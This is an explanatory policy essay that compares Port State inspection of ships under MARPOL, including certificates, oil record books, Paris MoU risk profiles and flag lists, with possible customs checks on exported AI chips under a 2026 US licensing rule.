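# Port State inspection of ships under MARPOL as a model for border checks on AI chips

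## Ships, ports and AI chips: the background

Port State control is the inspection of foreign ships in port to check that they meet international standards on safety, pollution and working conditions. An inspector who finds serious defects can detain the ship until the owner fixes them. Much of this work concerns MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, which States adopted in 1973 and modified in 1978. The system has run for more than forty years without an international police force. Each country's own officers inspect the ships that choose to call at its ports.

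AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States requires a licence to export the most capable ones to China and some other countries. Customs and export-control officers can stop a shipment at an airport much as a harbour inspector can stop a ship. Lawyers have written about port inspection for pollution, fishing and seafarers' labour, but research on chip controls has developed separately, so most comparisons between the two are new and have no settled literature behind them.

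### Flag, coastal and port State

A ship can do harm at any point in a voyage, and much of the voyage is outside any country's territory. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) therefore divides the policing of ships among countries according to their connection with each ship.

A ship's flag State is the country where it is registered. On the high seas, the flag State has exclusive jurisdiction over it, with few exceptions. Part XII of UNCLOS, *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, sets out the flag State's duties on pollution. It must make its ships follow the international rules wherever they sail, ensure they carry the required certificates, and inspect them periodically to check that the certificates match the ship. It must also investigate alleged violations and set penalties severe enough to discourage them.

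The coastal State is the country whose waters a ship passes through, and its powers shrink with distance from shore. In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out, it may inspect a ship if it has clear grounds to suspect the ship of polluting there, and it may prosecute if the evidence supports a case. In the exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles out, the same suspicion only allows it to ask for information such as the ship's identity, port of registry, and last and next ports of call. To board the ship there, it needs grounds to believe in a substantial discharge that causes or threatens significant pollution, and the ship must have refused to answer or given an answer plainly at odds with the facts. To detain the ship, it needs clear objective evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage.

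The port State is the country whose port a foreign ship has entered. Inspecting a ship there is far easier than at sea because it is moored, with its papers, tanks and crew on board. Under Article 218 of UNCLOS, the port State may also prosecute some discharges that took place outside its own waters. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are exempt from all of Part XII of UNCLOS, which covers protection of the marine environment.

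### Why flag States were not enough

Each country decides which ships it will register. Some accept only ships with a tie to the country through ownership or crew. Others run what the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls an open registry, which foreign owners may use. IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* says that no binding international framework governs the registration process itself. States negotiated a convention on registration in 1986, but it has never entered into force.

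Open registries grew quickly after the Second World War, first in Panama, Liberia and Honduras. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, describes how lower taxes and lighter regulation attracted owners, while trade unions feared for safety and labour conditions. The weakness of this arrangement is that the country that is supposed to discipline the ship earns money from having it on the register, and an owner who finds one flag too strict can move to another.

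UNCLOS contains a partial answer. Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag State but does not define the phrase. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered the requirement in 1999, in the case of the *Saiga*, a ship that flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because no genuine link existed. The judges rejected the argument, holding that the requirement exists to make flag States carry out their duties better and that other countries cannot use it to challenge a registration. A country that suspects a flag State of poor control can report its suspicion to that State.

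Ships are now commonly registered outside their owners' countries. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), statistics from the UN's trade and development body, the largest shipowning countries at the start of 2026 were Greece, China and Japan, while the largest registers were Liberia (447 million deadweight tons, a measure of carrying capacity), Panama (350 million) and the Marshall Islands (318 million). Those three registers hold about 45% of the world fleet's 2.5 billion tons. Estimates of the share held by all open registries depend on what the estimator counts. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts it at more than 70%, while *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from ISL, a German institute for shipping economics, gives 55% for the ten largest alone.

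These figures do not show that enforcement is lax. The International Chamber of Shipping scores flag States on 19 criteria, including their ships' inspection records and the conventions they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers (Bahamas, Liberia, Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark. The Chamber is an industry body, and shipowners are the registries' customers, but its table rests largely on public inspection data. A small country can run a competent registry with a few offices in shipping hubs, reputable private surveyors and a willingness to remove bad ships from its register.

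The harder cases today are registries that do not want to control their ships. Since Western governments capped the price of Russian crude oil at the end of 2022, a "shadow fleet" of roughly 600 ageing tankers has carried oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, often under little-known flags. The trade journal Lloyd's List calls the registries that knowingly serve this fleet "flags of deceit". Gabon, Comoros, Cameroon and the Cook Islands are possible examples, past or present, though intent is hard to prove. These tankers usually stay out of foreign internal waters, where ports lie, and port inspectors cannot act against them while they do.

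### Port inspection as a second line of defence

Organised Port State control began in Europe. In 1978 several Western European maritime authorities drew up the Hague Memorandum, which dealt mainly with living and working conditions on board. That March, just before the memorandum took effect, the Liberian-flagged supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled its cargo of oil. According to the Paris MoU's own history, the public outcry pushed governments towards a broader agreement that also covered safety of life at sea and pollution. Fourteen countries signed it in Paris in January 1982, and inspections under it began on 1 July. *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, published by the Paris MoU, now lists 27 member authorities, with Russia suspended.

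Other regions copied the arrangement. IMO's *Port State Control* lists nine regional regimes, from the Caribbean to the Persian Gulf, as well as the separate system of the United States Coast Guard. IMO describes port inspection as a "second line of defence" against substandard ships and leaves primary responsibility with the flag State. A port officer normally starts with the certificates the flag State has issued and looks further only if there are clear grounds for doubt, so the port State checks the flag State's work without repeating it.

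### What MARPOL regulates

UNCLOS determines which State may make and enforce rules on pollution from ships. It leaves the technical content to "generally accepted international rules and standards", which States are to establish through the competent international organisation, in practice IMO. MARPOL is the main body of such rules.

Its history was slow at first. Too few States had ratified the 1973 text for it to take effect when a run of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977 prompted a new protocol, which absorbed the original, and the combined treaty entered into force on 2 October 1983. IMO's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL)* sets out its six technical annexes:

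- Annex I covers oil, from both routine operations and accidents, and since amendments of 1992 it has required double hulls on new tankers.
- Annex II covers noxious liquids carried in bulk, and bans any discharge of their residues within 12 miles of land.
- Annex III covers harmful substances in packaged form, with rules on packing, marking, labelling, documents and stowage.
- Annex IV covers sewage, which a ship may discharge only after treatment or at set distances from land.
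- Annex V covers garbage and completely bans the dumping of plastics at sea.
- Annex VI covers air pollution, chiefly sulphur and nitrogen oxides from exhausts, and since 2011 has included energy-efficiency rules.

Most of MARPOL concerns the ship and what comes out of it. Annex III is closest to a customs officer's work, because it deals with packages and whether their labels are accurate.

MARPOL also has its own inspection power in Article 5, which allows authorised officers to inspect a ship that must hold a certificate while it is in a member's port. South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* reproduces the article in a schedule.

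### Why a port State has power at all

A port State has authority over visiting ships independently of MARPOL. Ryngaert and Ringbom (2016) set out the usual argument in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on port State jurisdiction. A port is part of the State's territory, and foreign ships have no general right to enter it unless a treaty gives them one. A State that may refuse entry may also allow it on conditions, and a ship that comes in must obey local law like any foreign visitor. A State can therefore set stricter terms than conventions such as MARPOL do, provided that no treaty rules them out. Under Article 211 of UNCLOS, a State that makes entry depend on its own pollution requirements must publish them and notify the competent international organisation.

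Ryngaert and Ringbom distinguish a port State's power to enforce a rule from its power to make one. Officers who board a ship at the quay are enforcing law inside their own territory, and nobody disputes that they may. The State's authority to make the rule is less certain, especially if the rule concerns conduct on the high seas. Courts have disagreed about how far such rules can reach. In *Sellers v Maritime Safety Inspector* (1999), a New Zealand court struck down a port measure because of its effect on the high seas. In 2006 a Swedish court allowed the port of Helsingborg to impose its own equipment standards on regular ferries to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions in the port.

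A port State can justify turning a ship away more easily than fining its owner, because exclusion only withholds a benefit the ship had no right to. Ryngaert and Ringbom call this a paradox, since a ban from many ports at once usually hurts an owner more than a fine. They find the strongest outside limit on port States' power in trade law, including the freedom of transit that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) guarantees. They add that States use this power when it serves their own interests and when ships have few other ports to choose from.

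### What crosses borders in AI

A ship arrives in port whole, but a training cluster, the set of machines that trains a large AI model, arrives as separate goods and is assembled only in the data centre. The chips often come from factories in Taiwan. Manufacturers mount them on circuit boards and build the boards into servers, typically with eight chips in each. Racks, power equipment, cables and the switches that connect the servers may come from other suppliers in other countries. Servers are expensive for their weight, so they often go by air.

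Suppose a company orders 1,024 chips in 128 servers. The servers weigh roughly 130 kilograms each before packing, or about 17 tonnes in total, which is well under a quarter of what a large cargo aircraft can lift. The seller might send them in five consignments over two months through two airports, with the switches following from a third. An officer at any of these airports would see only some crates, an invoice, an air waybill and a customs declaration with a buyer's name, rather than a cluster.

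American rules classify the chips by total processing performance (TPP). The calculation starts from the greatest number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform in a second, in trillions. It doubles that figure, because each step counts as two operations, and multiplies by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip is handling:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

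Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The newer H200 has the same TPP and faster memory. Both fall under the TPP ceiling of 21,000 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses exports of AI chips. The rule also has a memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second, since a chip's speed at AI work depends on how fast it can fetch data as well as how fast it can calculate.

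Total processing performance (TPP) is measured per chip, so it is the same whether a crate holds one chip or a thousand. The rule limits quantity separately, by capping shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An officer cannot see a chip's TPP from outside the box, but the model number and the papers offer clues. A laboratory test can confirm them.

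An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. The rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under both ceilings that are bound for users in China or Macau, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. The change applies only to exports from the United States. Re-exports, which are shipments of goods under American export controls from one foreign country to another, remain under the presumption of denial when they send the same chips to China, as do direct shipments from factories abroad. An American laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before they leave, so a chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Shanghai has to pass through the United States first to qualify for case-by-case review.

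Goods are in transit when they pass through a country, without entering its market, on their way to another. A free trade zone is an area, often beside a port or airport, that a country treats as outside its customs territory for the purpose of duties and taxes. Traders can store and repack goods there and send them on with fewer formalities than for an ordinary import. Jebel Ali in Dubai is a large example. A free trade zone remains under the country's sovereignty, including its criminal law.

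### From ships to goods

Customs officers can exercise power over a crate of servers without a new treaty. Goods on a country's territory are subject to its law, as a ship in harbour is, and customs services everywhere can demand a declaration, open a package and hold or seize what their national law forbids. Goods in transit are a harder case because the GATT guarantee of free passage covers crates as well as ships, although the agreement also has a security exception that governments can invoke for export controls.

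Inspectors in Rotterdam and Singapore hold a tanker to the same standard, MARPOL. No comparable treaty exists for AI chips, and an officer at a transit airport enforces that country's own law, which may not prohibit a shipment that the United States has forbidden.

The exporting country resembles a flag State in one respect. The United States claims authority over its controlled chips wherever they go, through its rules on re-exports and on transfers within a foreign country, just as a flag State's jurisdiction travels with the ship. Flag States were weak because shipowners could choose a more lenient register, whereas the buyer of an Nvidia chip cannot re-register it to escape American law. American control is weak because the United States has too few officers in the places where the chips end up. That is one reason to ask whether transit and importing countries could serve as a second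 line of defence.

The two cases also differ in timing. An illegal discharge usually happens before the ship reaches port, and it can leave evidence in the ship's tanks and records. Diversion, the sending of controlled goods to a buyer or country not named in the licence or declaration, may not happen until weeks after the goods have properly cleared customs. A ship also returns to ports that have a record of its last inspection, under an identification number it keeps for life. Goods that pass through customs may never come back, but the exporter, freight company and buyer may well be involved in later shipments. Much of the comparison depends on whether checks on them can serve the same purpose as repeated inspection of ships.

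## Certificates, first checks and closer inspections

A port officer who boards a foreign ship to check compliance with MARPOL starts with the ship's certificates. Whether the inspection stops there depends largely on what the certificates contain and how far other countries must trust them.

### The certificate and its issuer

The main document for oil is the International Oil Pollution Prevention (IOPP) certificate. Annex I of MARPOL requires one on every oil tanker of at least 150 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and every other ship of at least 400 that sails to foreign ports. A surveyor examines the ship before it enters service. The certificate then lasts up to five years, with a further survey each year. A supplement lists the ship's pollution-prevention equipment, including the separator that cleans oily water and the tanks that hold oily waste, so an inspector can check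 the list against the machinery in the engine room.

The flag State is responsible for the certificate, but a private company often does the survey. Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register, DNV and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) began by telling insurers which ships were sound. They write technical standards for hulls and machinery and check ships against them. Many flag States also authorise them to carry out the surveys that treaties require and to issue the certificates. A register with a small staff and hundreds of millions of tons of shipping could hardly do all this work itself.

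Article 11 of MARPOL requires each member to send IMO a list of the non-governmental agencies that act for it and specimens of its certificates, according to the treaty text in the University of Oregon's IEA Database Project. IMO circulates both to the other members. An officer who doubts a certificate can therefore find out who had the authority to issue it and what a genuine one looks like.

The shipowner chooses the society and pays its fees, which gives the society a reason not to be too strict. Port inspections are an outside check on its work. *PSC Annual Report 2025*, from the Indian Register of Shipping (IRClass), counts 30 detentions in 498 inspections of ships the society had classed, or about 6%. Those detentions may be for defects of any kind, including ones that arose after the last survey, so the figure does not show how many certificates were wrong when issued.

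Article 5(1) obliges members to accept each other's certificates as if they had issued them, so a Dutch officer must treat a Liberian certificate as a Dutch one. A ship that calls at twenty countries therefore does not need twenty surveys, but the officer starts by trusting a surveyor whom the port State did not choose.

### The first check

Article 5(2) of MARPOL limits port officers to verifying that a valid certificate is on board, unless there are clear grounds for believing that the ship or its equipment does not substantially match the certificate. In that case, or if the ship has no valid certificate, the port State must keep it in port until it can sail without an unreasonable threat of harm to the marine environment. The port State may, however, let the ship go to the nearest suitable repair yard.

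IMO's Procedures for Port State Control contain the detailed instructions, and the IMO Assembly revises them every two years. The current version, Resolution A.1206(34), replaced Resolution A.1185(33) of 2023 on 1 January 2026. The Procedures are not binding, but regional regimes such as the Paris and Tokyo memoranda apply them widely, according to Maritime Cyprus' *IMO: Revised Port State Control (PSC) Procedures* (2026), a trade news report. Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026), an alert from a large flag State to its shipowners, explains that the new version keeps the two stages of inspection, initial and more detailed, with most changes in the appendices.

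The Procedures expand the treaty's narrow first check by having the officer form an impression of the ship, its equipment and its crew as well as read the papers. The officer starts on the quay, looking for rust, unrepaired damage and the state of the paint, and continues on the way to the master's office. This matters because an officer who could look only at documents would seldom find a reason to look at anything else. If the papers are in order and the ship seems well kept, the inspection ends there.

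Article 6 of MARPOL separately allows officers to inspect a ship in port to find out whether it has discharged harmful substances illegally, without requiring clear grounds. A member may also inspect at the request of another member that supplies sufficient evidence of an illegal discharge "in any place". If the inspection indicates a violation, the port State reports it to the flag State, which must investigate and, if the evidence is sufficient, prosecute.

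### Clear grounds

MARPOL does not define clear grounds any further, but the Procedures give examples, which RISK4SEA, a company that analyses port inspections, reproduces. They include an invalid certificate, required papers that are missing, incomplete or false, a badly corroded hull, and serious defects in the pollution equipment. Clear grounds also include evidence that the crew cannot carry out essential operations and signs that key crew members cannot talk to one another. A report or complaint that the ship appears substandard also counts, so a pilot, a sailor or another port can prompt a closer inspection before any officer has boarded.

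The list is open-ended, and several items depend heavily on the officer's judgement. One officer may be alarmed by an engineer's confused answer, while another may attribute it to a language barrier. The Procedures are partly intended to reduce such differences.

The 1973 text of MARPOL refers only to the condition of the ship and its equipment. Amendments adopted in November 1994 extended port State control to operational requirements from 3 March 1996, according to a list on Slov-Lex (2025), Slovakia's official law portal. Officers could then also check whether the crew knew how to use the equipment.

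The 2025 Procedures go further in that direction. The Bahamas Maritime Authority tells owners to expect much less tolerance of "paper compliance". According to the Panama Maritime Authority's *Procedure for Port State Control (PSC), 2025 amendments* (2026), inspectors may detain a ship if a crew member cannot show how to operate the oily-water separator, even if the separator works. Both documents come from flag States whose ships face the inspections, so they may stress the worst case, but they agree on the direction of change.

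Some ships get a fuller inspection whether or not there are clear grounds. *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026), British guidance on the Paris rules, provides for expanded inspections of high-risk ships once six months have passed since their last inspection in the region. Tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old also get them at set intervals.

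### In the engine room

Oil, fuel and water leak into the bilge, the bottom of a ship's engine room. Annex I allows a ship under way to pump out this oily water if it has passed through filtering equipment and contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million, about a tablespoon per cubic metre.

*Testing and inspection of oil filtering equipment (MEPC.107(49))* (2025), a notice from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), describes how the equipment works. A pump draws bilge water into the separator, which removes most of the oil. A thin line carries a sample of the cleaned water to a monitor that measures the remaining oil. If the oil content exceeds 15 parts per million, an alarm sounds and an automatic device stops the discharge. Piping allows the water to be recirculated.

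Several papers stand behind this machinery, each with a different purpose:

- The type-approval certificate shows that a model of separator or alarm has passed tests against IMO's specifications. IMO's *Resolution MEPC.107(49)* (2003) contains a standard form for each.
- The IOPP certificate and its supplement show that a surveyor found approved equipment on this particular ship.
- The calibration certificate concerns the individual alarm. Under IMO's *Resolution MEPC.285(70)* (2016), the manufacturer or someone it authorises must check the alarm's accuracy at least every five years, and the ship must keep the certificate on board.

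In a closer inspection, officers test whether the equipment works as certified. According to an earlier AMSA notice, the monitor should respond to a change in the sample within 5 seconds, and the whole system should stop the discharge in under 20 seconds. Australian inspectors test this by cutting off the sample water. If the alarm stays silent and the discharge valve stays open, a crew could pump out unmeasured water just by closing a small valve to cut off the sample.

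That test has caused trouble for owners with genuine certificates. ABS's *Letter to Industry-Oily Water Separator Issues and Flow Switch* describes recent detentions of ships whose overboard valve kept discharging after the sample water had stopped. AMSA accepts that the 2003 resolution does not specifically require a flow or pressure sensor on the sample line, and ABS reports that IMO was discussing whether to provide for a flow switch. Even when a model has passed its approval tests and a surveyor has listed it correctly, the installation can have a gap that only a test on board reveals.

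The officers then check the tanks and the oil record book, which every ship that needs an IOPP certificate must keep. The engineers record each transfer of oily waste, each discharge through the separator with the time and the ship's position, each delivery to a reception facility on shore and each failure of the filtering equipment. The ship's officer in charge signs every entry, the master signs every completed page, and the book stays on board for three years after the last entry.

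The book is useful because an officer can compare it with the ship. Suppose a ship has burned 40 tonnes of heavy fuel a day for 25 days, or 1,000 tonnes. Cleaning heavy fuel before it goes into the engine leaves sludge, commonly estimated at about 1% of the fuel, which here is 10 tonnes. If the sludge tank holds 2 tonnes and the book shows no delivery to shore and no burning in the incinerator, 8 tonnes are unaccounted for. There may be an innocent reason, such as unusually clean fuel, but the officer can now ask the chief engineer about the 8-tonne gap and has good reason to look for a pipe that bypasses the separator or to have the crew unbolt the discharge pipe and look for oil inside.

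Annex I also lets an officer copy an entry in the record book and have the master certify the copy, which is then admissible in court as evidence of the facts in the entry. The United States has prosecuted many shipping companies for presenting false record books in its ports.

### The laboratory test for H200-class chips

AI chips have no international certificate. The nearest counterpart is the laboratory test in the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The test covers chips below the rule's limits on total processing performance (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second), such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

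In the licence application, the exporter first declares the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, packaged memory capacity, peak power use and interconnect bandwidth, which is the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips and devices. The exporter must explain any change in these specifications since the model was launched. The application must also include either the required certifications or a commitment to submit them before export. If it includes neither, BIS goes back to presuming that it will refuse the licence.

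An independent laboratory must then review every shipment, but it may test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. The laboratory, not the exporter, chooses the sample. It must confirm that the TPP, the two bandwidths and the memory capacity are no higher than the exporter declared. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certification to BIS. The rule as published in January does not set a sample size or a test method, although the strength of the result depends on both.

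The laboratory must meet stricter independence rules than a typical commercial testing service. It must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company based in Macau or in a country on the American arms-embargo list, which includes China, may control it. It cannot have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and it cannot earn anything from the export except its testing fee.

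The exporter still picks the laboratory, as a shipowner picks a classification society. Ownership rules do not stop laboratories from competing for customers by being quick and easy to deal with. Laboratories could also have few customers. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year, so one large chipmaker might account for much of a laboratory's export testing.

BIS may revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, by a letter to an exporter or a notice on its website. Every exporter that uses the laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS of a qualified replacement, which gives exporters a reason to choose a careful laboratory. In shipping, a port State can inspect a classification society's ships more often, but only the flag State can withdraw the society's authority to act on its behalf.

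### What each paper proves

A laboratory certificate shows that the chips in the sample were no more powerful than the exporter had declared. This protects against a seller who ships a faster chip under a slower one's name. It could also protect against a chip whose speed the maker has limited in software, if the laboratory checks whether a user could remove the limit. Nvidia restricted the speed at which some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency, and by 2022 mining programs had got round the restriction. The January rule does not expressly tell laboratories to check whether such limits can be removed.

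The test cannot show who will end up with the chips. An H200 bound for a licensed data centre gives the same result as an identical one that a middleman means to resell to the Chinese military. Chips that smugglers export without a licence never reach the laboratory.

Of the ship's papers, the type-approval certificate is closest to the chip test, since both concern the performance of a model. The chip test is better in one respect, because the laboratory takes its sample from the actual goods about to be shipped. The January rule has no equivalent of the IOPP certificate, which ties approved equipment to one named ship, or of the record book, which shows how the crew used that equipment.

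The rule deals with buyers' conduct through promises and descriptions. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. It must also list any intended remote users who are located in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is based in one of them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

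Much of this information comes from the buyer, and all of it dates from before the chips arrive. BIS has committed to routinely checking the accuracy of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit, so the checks may be rigorous or light. The rule does not schedule regular visits like a ship's annual surveys, or require the buyer to keep a running log that an inspector could compare with the machines. American exporters must keep records for five years, but these are the exporter's own records and mostly concern the sale.

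Such a log is technically possible because software can read a data-centre chip's serial number. An inspector could compare the listed chips and their locations with the racks, much as a port officer compares the oil record book with the sludge tank. Missing chips would be easier to establish than missing sludge because the inspector would not have to estimate how many there should be.

The documents also differ in who must accept them. Port officers in both Rotterdam and Santos must accept a valid IOPP certificate. The laboratory's certification goes to BIS, and a customs officer in Singapore or Dubai has no duty to accept it and may never see it.

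### A chip certificate, as an illustration

No government issues a certificate for AI chips that resembles the IOPP certificate, and no published proposal appears to model one on it. The table illustrates what such a document might contain to be useful to an officer at an import or transit airport. Some entries come from the January rule and others from the ship's papers.

| Entry | Content | How an officer could check it |
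|---|---|---|
| Goods | Model, quantity, and serial numbers of every server and the chips inside it | Count the crates and read the server labels; read the chip numbers by software if in doubt |
| Licence | Number, expiry date, permitted country and use | Look it up in a database run by the licensing agency |
| Consignee | Legal name of the final buyer and address of the data centre | Compare with the customs declaration and air waybill |
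| Test result | Laboratory, date, serial numbers of the tested chips, measured specifications | Check that the laboratory still has its qualification |
| Security features | Location checks or tamper protection that the maker has switched on, with the software version | Ask the maker, or test a server |
| Packing | Numbers of the seals on each crate | Look at the seals |

The serial numbers matter most because without them a dealer could use one genuine certificate to cover several shipments, or swap the chips after the test. They would also link a chip found in the wrong country to a particular licence, buyer and freight company. The manufacturer and the server maker would have to supply the list because the chips are already inside the servers when an officer sees them.

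No single body knows everything in the table. BIS already grants the licence, so it would be the natural issuer for American-controlled chips, and it could delegate the work, as flag States do. The laboratory could certify the performance, the chipmaker could supply the serial numbers, and a commercial inspection company could check and seal the crates. Some of these companies already inspect goods for governments before shipment, and one of them, Bureau Veritas, is also a classification society.

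The manufacturer could do nearly all of this itself at less cost, but it would then be certifying its own sales. Any arrangement that relies on private firms could borrow at least two safeguards from shipping. The licensing government would remain responsible for the certificate, and it would publish the list of authorised issuers and send specimens to other countries' customs services, as Article 11 of MARPOL requires for ships. An online register would be harder to forge than a paper specimen. It would also give the issuing government a record of which shipments foreign officers had checked, which some countries might dislike.

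Unlike port officers, customs officers would not legally need clear grounds for a closer inspection, except perhaps for goods in transit, to which the GATT guarantees free passage. A clear-grounds rule would still be useful as a promise to traders that goods with a valid certificate would normally pass quickly, and it could help officers decide which crates to inspect closely.

BIS already publishes "red flags" that should make an exporter suspicious, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who is evasive about the use of the goods. For officers at a border, clear grounds for a closer inspection might include, again as an illustration:

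- a certificate that is missing, has expired or names a different consignee from the air waybill;
- a seal that is broken, or a server label with a serial number that is not on the list;
- crates that weigh far more or less than the declared number of servers should;
- a serial number that another country's customs service has already recorded as delivered;
- a report from the manufacturer, a competitor or an employee that the buyer is a front;
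- an importer who cannot explain how it will use the servers.

Asking a buyer where the servers will run and how they will be powered resembles checking whether a ship's crew can work the oily-water separator. A company that has bought 128 eight-chip servers needs about 1.3 megawatts to run them at full load, not counting cooling. A real operator can name the building and the power contract at once. A reseller may struggle, although a well-prepared smuggler could rent space in a data centre and produce the contract.

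A closer inspection would be harder for chips than for a ship. Officers could catch a crude substitution by opening a crate in a warehouse and comparing server labels. Reading the serial numbers of the chips inside means taking the server apart or powering it up, and a server can draw about 10 kilowatts. Few cargo sheds have the power supply or the staff for this. Officers might send one or two servers from a suspicious consignment to a laboratory near the airport and hold the rest until the result came back.

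If the certificate listed security features, inspectors could test them the way AMSA tests the 15 parts-per-million alarm, by interrupting the signal and watching what happens. If a chip is meant to confirm its location regularly with a remote computer, they would block the connection. If the chip kept working indefinitely, a smuggler could defeat the feature by unplugging a cable, and the certificate entry would give very little assurance.

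## Choosing which ships or shipments to inspect

Port and customs officers cannot examine every engine room or crate of servers, so they must choose which to inspect before they have seen anything. The members of the Paris memorandum choose ships using a points system with public rules.

### The ship risk profile

The members share a database called THETIS, which the European Maritime Safety Agency hosts. It holds each ship's certificates, port calls and past inspections, and sorts ships into high, standard and low risk. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, the system recalculates every profile overnight. A bad inspection of one ship can therefore raise the risk rating of another under the same management by the next morning.

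A ship with five or more points is high risk. The table shows the current points and those that EU countries must apply from July 2027 under the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024).

| Factor | Points now | Points from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 1 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
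| Flag with a poor record | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Classification society with a poor record | 1 | 1 |
| Management company with a poor record | 2 | 2 |
| At least two detentions in the past 36 months | 1 | 1 |
| More than six defects in one inspection in the past 36 months | none | 1 |
| More than two pollution-related defects in one inspection in the past 36 months | none | 1 |

A 15-year-old bulk carrier under one of the worst flags now scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 and is high risk even if its own record is spotless. From July 2027 such a ship will score 4, and will be high risk only if its own record or that of its company or classification society adds a point. The change gives less weight to the type of ship and more to how its owner runs it, and it scores pollution separately.

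The points for ship type do not follow detention rates. Tankers and gas carriers get points that general cargo ships do not, but according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025*, 6.8% of inspections of general cargo ships in 2025 ended in detention, against 2.7% for oil tankers and 1.4% for gas carriers. This makes sense if the points also reflect how much harm an accident would do, since a tanker accident can ruin a coastline.

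A low-risk ship, by contrast, must meet every condition listed in the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*. The flag must be on the Paris White List and have undergone an IMO audit. The classification society and the company must both have high ratings, and the society must also have EU recognition. Officers must have inspected the ship at least once in the past 36 months and found no more than five defects each time. A ship that is new to the region therefore cannot be low risk, however good it is. Every ship that is neither high nor low risk is standard risk.

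A ship's risk profile sets the interval between inspections. Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship is due five to six months after its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months. Officers may inspect a ship during that window, when it is Priority II, and must inspect it once the window has closed and it becomes Priority I. But the new directive lets an EU country miss up to 10% of the Priority I ships that call at its ports.

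Two kinds of event can bring an inspection forward. An "overriding factor", such as a first visit after a ban from the region's ports, makes the ship Priority I at once. An "unexpected factor" leaves the decision to inspect to the officers' judgement. The directive's examples include a pilot's report of something wrong, a complaint from a crew member, trouble with the cargo, and reliable information that the ship is riskier than its profile suggests. Any inspection, whatever prompted it, restarts the interval before the next periodic one.

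The Asia-Pacific regime also uses risk profiles. In the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, high-risk ships account for 41% of 35,546 inspections and low-risk ships for 13%. Officers there inspected about two-thirds of the individual ships that visited the region. Customs services open a far smaller share of consignments, so choosing well matters more for them.

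### The White, Grey and Black List

The points for a ship's flag come from a list that the Paris MoU publishes each year. The list covers inspections and detentions over three years for every flag with at least 30 inspections. The Paris MoU tests whether a flag's number of detentions is too far from what an agreed rate of 7% would predict for chance to be a likely explanation. It does this because raw detention rates would be unfair to small registers, where two or three unlucky inspections can double the rate.

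Suppose that every inspection has a 7% chance of ending in detention. After N inspections, the expected number of detentions is N × 0.07. The actual number will vary around that figure, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of such variation, is √(N × 0.07 × 0.93), where 0.93 is the chance that the ship goes free. If the variation follows a bell curve, only 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and another 5% are equally far below it. Detentions come in whole numbers and a bell curve is smooth, so the formula also moves each limit outwards by half a detention:

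Black-to-Grey limit = N × 0.07 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Grey-to-White limit = N × 0.07 − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag with more detentions than the first limit is Black, and one with fewer than the second is White. The flags in between are Grey.

Officers inspected Liberian ships 6,319 times from 2023 to 2025. At a 7% detention rate, the expected number of detentions is 442.3, with a standard deviation of 20.3. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.645 gives 33.4, so the limits are 476 and 408. Officers detained Liberian ships 276 times, well below the lower limit, which puts Liberia on the White list.

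Officers inspected Tanzanian ships 205 times and detained them 59 times, or in 29% of inspections. For 205 inspections, the expected number of detentions is 14.4 and the standard deviation is 3.7, so the Black limit is 21. Tanzania is on the Black list because its detentions exceed that limit.

The test allows small registers a higher detention rate because their results vary more. Liberia would turn Black at a rate of about 7.5%, and Tanzania at about 10%.

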